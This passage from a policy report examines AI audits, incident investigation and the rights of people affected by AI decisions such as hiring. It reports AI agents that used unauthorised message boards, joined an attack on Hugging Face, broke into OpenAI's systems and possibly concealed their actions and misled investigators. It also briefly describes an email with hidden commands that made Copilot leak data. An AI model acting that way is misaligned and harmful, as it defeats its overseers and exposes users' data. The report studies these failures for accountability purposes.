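The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels apply to the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can give a false picture of the rest. A company might have a well-tested public chatbot and a riskier internal model that the auditor never sees. It might also relax a filter the week after the audit.

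| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety documents, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
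| 3. High | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no secret training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the auditor's monitoring; collusion |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even assuming it tried to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

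To check the 0.5% claim, a level 1 auditor could try its own harmful requests and report whether the results were similar. A level 2 auditor could repeat the developer's test and confirm that customers use the same model. Only auditors at the higher levels would deal with a company that was hiding a less safe version.

When the paper came out in January 2026, no one had gone beyond level 1. METR's 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 would probably count as level 1 at most. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. It suggests that levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of auditing but also an interest in more of it.

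### Documenting the audit itself

"No serious problems found" means little if the auditor had two days, saw only what the company chose to show and hoped for more work from it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a record of the audit to go with its findings, either as a separate document or as part of a system card. It covers six topics:

- who the auditors were, including their expertise and background
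- what they examined, and when the findings will be out of date
- how they tested it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the company chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections

Auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 against this list. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Seven specified the access or resources available. Three gave details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly for people who had provided a human comparison in the tests rather than for the evaluators. None stated when its findings would expire. The scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were. Many of the 20 were developers' own documents,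 so some had no outside auditor to describe.

Official guidance was little better. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight called for disclosing matters such as conflicts of interest, and two called for disclosing the auditors' access and resources.

An expiry condition would be especially useful to the hospital. The auditor of the triage tool might state that the results no longer apply once the vendor replaces the underlying model. Otherwise the hospital could rely on an audit of a product it no longer uses.

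### What an incident investigator needs

An incident investigator has to reconstruct one failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group the possible causes into faults in the system, such as bad training data; problems in its circumstances, such as a malicious web page; and errors in how the agent handled the task. They work out which evidence could tell these causes apart.

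The table applies their list to the case of the man with chest pain and compares the list with the four report formats described earlier: the OECD's, the EU's two forms, and Dixon and Frase's proposal.

| Evidence | What it could show | Formats that ask for it by name |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Whether the words "chest pain" reached the model | EU form for general-purpose models |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model overlooked the pain or misjudged its importance | None |
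| Software version | Whether other hospitals have the same fault | OECD (optional); EU form for high-risk systems |
| Model or system card | Whether the developer had tested for this kind of error | Dixon and Frase |
| Other tools the system used, and their errors | Whether it failed to load the man's medical history | None |

Ezell and colleagues propose that a company's first report include the model version, the settings, links to public documents and a redacted log. The company would keep the full logs, records of recent changes and details of each tool, and share them with investigators on request. For the most serious incidents, it would let investigators run the same version of the model under the same conditions.

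Public accounts of incidents seldom give auditors enough detail to determine why a system failed or how well it was repaired. After researchers showed that an email containing hidden commands could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories explained what had happened. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Copilot had misclassified the commands as the user's own or had classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They also couldn't judge how well the fix worked without the logs and details of the repair.

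Logs can be deleted before an investigator asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. If the hospital took six weeks to connect the heart attack with the tool, the investigator might have to rely on whatever the vendor had saved. Longer storage would help, but these logs contain patients' notes. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest keeping logs longer only where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, which could reasonably include an emergency department.

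### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

The attack on Hugging Face led to a rare outside investigation of an AI incident. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

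OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July 2026. This left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had begun in May, and the part of the break-in at OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators agreed to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

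They agreed not to pursue several others:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already described what a thorough investigation would require, and OpenAI provided about half of it.

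| METR's requirement | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | No access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Staff interviews | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. Wijk and colleagues state that they noted any other redactions that were important to their conclusions.

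The amount of material also limited the investigators, who relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts even though the same model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

OpenAI cooperated in other ways. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice and supplied more data each time. The investigators call the exercise "an excellent precedent". Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but they leave open whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but hardly touched on the company's "organizational failures". An investigator with legal powers could have chosen its own dates and questions.

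### Security, secrets and cost

The security and trade-secret concerns that keep information out of published cards also apply to sharing it with auditors. Deeper access adds a risk, because someone who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards.

Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal protections against leaks. Auditors could run white-box tests through a controlled connection that doesn't let them copy the model, or write tests on a mock version for the company to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could penalize leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

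Secure rooms and confidentiality agreements are ordinary business practice, and companies considering a merger already let separate "clean teams" study each other's secrets. Technical protection is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small models not in commercial use.

Auditors can also issue two reports: a full version for the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, and a redacted version for the public. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would discourage companies from using secrecy as an excuse, though someone independent would have to settle disputes.

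Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A $1 million audit would be a small expense for a developer with $500 million in revenue. It could ruin the triage vendor, but the vendor doesn't need one. An outside statistician with the notes of 1,000 past patients could check the vendor's main accuracy claim for far less.

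Who pays for audits may be a harder problem than how much they pay. An auditor that depends on the developer for its fee, or just for access next year, has a reason to be lenient. The paper recommends finding ways to pay auditors that avoid this dependence, and it would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer.

### Where the law requires an outside audit

No US state yet requires audits of frontier developers. Illinois will start requiring them on 1 January 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York dropped a similar requirement from its RAISE Act, and California's SB 53 became law without one.

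Illinois will require auditors to have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

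DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks, and each company writes its own framework. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without judging whether they were the right tests. Cooley (2026), a law firm, describes the audit requirement as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work, which may overstate what an audit would show. The law also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

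The EU's code of practice asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test the most capable models. Developers can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator. The code is voluntary, and the evaluators test models rather than audit companies.

New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires outside audits of very large online platforms, but neither law covers the triage vendor. The vendor would assess its own tool under the AI Act, unless the tool was a medical device that already needed approval from an outside certifying body. The hospital can still demand a contractual right to audit, including access to the logs behind any patient's result.

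## What do affected people need, and do these records give it to them?

Suppose a 54-year-old woman applies for a job as an office manager and gets a rejection email nine minutes later. She suspects that software made the decision. To challenge it, she needs to know whether the employer used AI, why the tool gave her a low score, how to get a person to review her application and where to complain. She would find very little of this in model cards, incident databases or content marks.

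| Her question | Model card | Incident database | Watermark or content label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI help to reject me? | No, because a card describes a product and not who uses it | Only if someone has already reported this employer | It might show that AI wrote the email, but not that AI ranked the applicants |
| Why was I rejected? | At best, error rates for groups like hers | No | No |
| How can I challenge the decision? | No | No | No |
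| Where can I complain? | Perhaps a contact address at the developer | It may record her complaint but can't order a remedy | No |

She couldn't even find the right model card without the name of the product, which the employer has no obvious reason to give her.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to give applicants some of this information. Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor tests it for bias every year and the employer posts the results on its website and gives the required notices. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

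The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that published the 0.75 and kept using the tool would still comply. The audit doesn't cover age, so it wouldn't help the office manager if the tool penalised people over fifty.

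For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might.

| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
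| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents, but the study couldn't show that any employer that posted nothing was breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Because coverage depends on how the tool is used, two companies could use the same software and only one would have to publish anything. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets these criteria.

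The study lists seven possible reasons for an employer's silence. The employer might use no such tool, not know about the law, believe that the law doesn't apply, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have kept a finished audit private, sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents where the students couldn't find them. Only some of these would break the law, and an outsider can't tell which one applies. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

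The published results are also probably better than those of the market as a whole. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on sale, and perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began. Although this doesn't prove that employers hide bad audits, they have a financial reason to. The city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.75 could be evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

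The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant work. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers send afterwards. The count is therefore a low estimate, made when the law was five months old.

### What auditors found two years later

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

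The department mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. To complain by phone, an applicant would have had to suspect that an employer had used AI without telling her, and then her call would have had to reach the department. When *Null Compliance* came out in 2024, its researchers knew of no complaints.

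The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These steps could matter more than better paperwork, because an investigator who watches a recruiter at work can see how much the recruiter relies on the score. Posted documents don't show this, and it determines whether the law applies.

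Even with perfect enforcement, the office manager would have a fairly weak right. The employer must tell applicants in the notice that they can ask for a different selection process, but it doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Applicants who want to opt out may therefore have to give up applying for the job.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

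She would have a stronger claim if she had applied for the job in the European Union, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives individuals the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The EU's highest court explained what that phrase means in February 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated their credit too poor. The firm didn't adequately explain the score. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling in the case, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to say how far different data would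 have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.

A useful answer for the office manager might be that the tool counted her 14 months out of work against her and would have passed her to a recruiter if the gap had been under a year. She could then point out that she had spent those months on a course the tool did not recognise. A model card, however detailed, could not give her this answer because it describes how the tool treats people in general.

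The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. A reader of a system card has nobody to ask for such a review when a developer blacks out a paragraph, so the customer with the €10 phone contract is better protected in this respect.

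The main weakness is that the GDPR's special rules on automated decisions cover only those "based solely on automated processing", so an employer could argue that they don't apply because a recruiter made the final choice. An earlier ruling, from 2023, limits this defence. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score from another company counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The defence would probably fail if the recruiter accepted every ranking from a vendor's tool, but it might succeed if the recruiter treated the ranking as a minor factor.

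Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover those cases too. It lets people ask the deployer, here the employer, to explain the part a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of the decision itself. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists both recruitment and emergency triage as sensitive uses, so a patient could ask the hospital for the same explanation.

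It is less clear when people can start asking. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Digital Omnibus did not change it. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so, read literally, it already applies. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so an employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027.

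The same postponed sections contain the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Even on the reading that favours her, the office manager may have a right to an explanation more than a year before the AI Act requires anyone to tell her that such a system is involved. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

### Public registers

A public register could help with her first question by listing which organisations use which tools. The existing ones mostly cover governments.

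In 2024 the British government told its departments to publish standard records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions about the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by that January. New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' tools, but it relies on the agencies to report their own (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson said the March 2026 edition listed a record number of tools. Agencies may have been reporting more fully, or they may have been using more AI. Without an independent count of the tools in use, nobody can say how complete either register is, and the Cornell students had the same problem with employers.

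The EU database will also cover private vendors, who must register high-risk systems and systems for sensitive uses that they have judged not to pose a significant risk. The European Union kept this second group in the database when it passed the Digital Omnibus, calling registration "crucial" for public accountability, but reduced the information that vendors must supply. National authorities can ask why a vendor judged a system to be low-risk, but the public sees only the entry.

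The database will mainly list products. Public bodies have to register their use of a high-risk system, but private employers generally don't. The office manager could learn that a hiring tool is on sale in Europe and still not know whether the employer used it on her application.

### Where people can report harm

Some harms come to light only if the people affected report them. Sidhu and colleagues say this of harms with diffuse effects, which neither the developer nor the deployer may be able to detect. For example, a hiring tool can wrongly reject one good applicant in fifty without crashing or triggering an alert. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most new incidents, but reports from patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped.

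The available reporting channels suit her badly. Cal OES runs a confidential portal for the public, but it takes reports of critical safety incidents, and a lost job would not qualify. The AI Incident Database would consider her story, but she could tell its editors little beyond the employer's name and her suspicion. Wei and Heim doubt that such databases can do much for accountability beyond raising awareness. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to set up channels where users can report problems. All of these channels depend on people knowing that something has happened. Nobody could have complained about the Medicare breach in the three months before Australia's government found out about it.

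People can also report flaws before anyone is harmed. A flaw is a fault in the system, while an incident is an event in which the fault hurt someone or could have. If the office manager resubmits her application without the year she left school and the tool invites her to an interview, she has evidence of a possible flaw, though one attempt proves little.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, modelled on the way security researchers tell companies about software bugs. It would have a standard report form, disclosure programmes with legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a way to send one report to every company whose product might have the same flaw. The legal protection matters because a company's terms of use may forbid this kind of testing. The proposal covers general-purpose AI and is written for outside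 researchers, so most rejected applicants would need help to use it.

### How separate complaints can become evidence

The office manager can't tell from one rejection whether the hiring tool treats older applicants worse. She needs to compare her experience with other people's. This is why lawsuits over algorithmic discrimination often start with one person and become class actions.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how to make the comparison from complaints alone. Their method asks whether a group accounts for a larger share of the complaints than of the people the system has dealt with. Suppose people over fifty make up 20% of a tool's applicants but 35% of those who complain:

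over-representation = 35% / 20% = 1.75

Older applicants complain 1.75 times as often as the average applicant. They may be wrongly rejected more often, or they may just be more likely to complain when they are. If they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per wrongful rejection as the average, their risk of wrongful rejection must be at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. The people running the system can't observe the 1.25, so they have to assume it or estimate it from other evidence, and the 1.4 is only as reliable as that assumption or estimate.

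Checking after every complaint allows the earliest possible alarm, but with enough checks some group will look over-represented by chance. One of the paper's solutions is to treat the complaints as a series of bets.

Suppose the alarm is for groups with more than 1.2 times their expected share, which for the over-fifties means more than 24% of complaints. The software starts with an imaginary stake of 1. In a simple version, it multiplies the stake by 1.38 whenever a complaint comes from someone over fifty, and by 0.88 whenever it comes from anyone else. If the true share is exactly 24%, the game is fair:

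(0.24 × 1.38) + (0.76 × 0.88) = 1

In a fair game, a stake of 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. So if the software watches ten groups and raises an alarm only when a stake reaches 100, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%. If the true share is 35%, the stake grows by about 3% per complaint and would typically pass 100 after about 155 complaints. The published method also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.

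The first test used real reports to America's national database of vaccine side effects. COVID-19 vaccines can cause a rare heart inflammation, mainly in young men. Dai and colleagues replayed the reports in the order they arrived and compared 29 groups by age and sex. With the threshold at twice a group's expected share, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, before studies confirmed the pattern. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, so the result shows how fast the method could have found the group, not that it would have discovered the problem unaided.

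The second test is closer to hiring. It used 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders, with simulated complaints because no complaints system existed. The researchers looked for groups in which people with healthy finances were unusually likely to be refused. At the lowest threshold, the method needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average, depending on who was assumed to complain. The groups it flagged first had a true risk around 1.7 times the average, so it found real disparities even when many complaints came from people a lender might reasonably have refused. At the highest threshold, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints.

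A city whose hotline misdirected three-quarters of test calls about hiring tools would struggle to collect 400 complaints. The method also needs complaints about one identifiable system, which is why Dai and colleagues exclude news-based collections like the AI Incident Database. It also requires data on who used the system. The employer or vendor has that data and could publish the share of applicants in each group without revealing anything about how the tool works.

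Collecting complaints seems to achieve much less when no one combines them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) finds that many reporting systems have no deliberate way to combine complaints and appear to have had limited impact beyond the individual reports.

### What people without expertise ask for

The Cornell students' experience is some of the best evidence on whether ordinary readers can use published audits. They had an hour of training, more than any real applicant gets, and called the search time-consuming and frustrating. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits actually were. Several employers had buried the right page among privacy notices and diversity statements, and one published an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued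 that the law didn't cover its tool.

Finding an audit didn't help applicants much either. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, since some used the same vendor's report. The reports were mostly tables of selection rates and impact ratios, and the researchers judged that none explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Only three of the notices mentioned the kinds of data the tool used.

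In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people without AI expertise ask questions about two systems, one that predicts people's job prospects and one that monitors health, and gave them spoken answers. Participants who thought a system was risky wanted to know why anyone was deploying it, while those who saw little risk asked more about how it worked. Readers can find some information about how a system works in its model card, but not why a particular employer bought it, because the developer usually writes the card.

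The explanations made participants more confident, but they still struggled to understand the systems and to judge their own understanding. Some tried to leave the understanding to someone else, which is sensible and suggests that a simpler model card wouldn't solve the problem.

### Should someone else read the records for them?

It may be a mistake to judge model cards by whether affected people use them to seek remedies, as Mitchell and colleagues hoped they would. Patients rely on regulators and doctors to read clinical trial reports for them. Similarly, a union lawyer who understands impact ratios can read one audit on behalf of 10,000 applicants, and rewriting it for the applicants could remove detail the lawyer needs.

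The mortgage data that Dai and colleagues used are a good precedent. American lenders have to disclose their loan decisions in a public dataset that few borrowers will ever open. In 2021, two journalists at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, analysed it and found large racial disparities in approvals, even after accounting for applicants' finances. The borrowers didn't have to read anything, but the journalists had records of individual decisions, which are far more useful for finding such disparities than a vendor's summary of its own tests.

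Relying on intermediaries has risks too. New York City's department was supposed to read employers' audits for the public, but missed at least 16 of the potential problems that the Comptroller's staff found in the same documents. An intermediary also can't ask for an explanation of a decision until someone brings it the case, and under the GDPR the right to ask belongs to the person concerned.

The two groups therefore need different documents. The lawyer, journalist or regulator needs the full audit, the error rates and the make-up of the applicant pool. The office manager needs a few lines in her rejection email giving the tool's name, the main reason for the result, contact details for a person who can change it, and the authority that takes complaints. The employer already knows most of this when it sends the email and could get the rest from its vendor.
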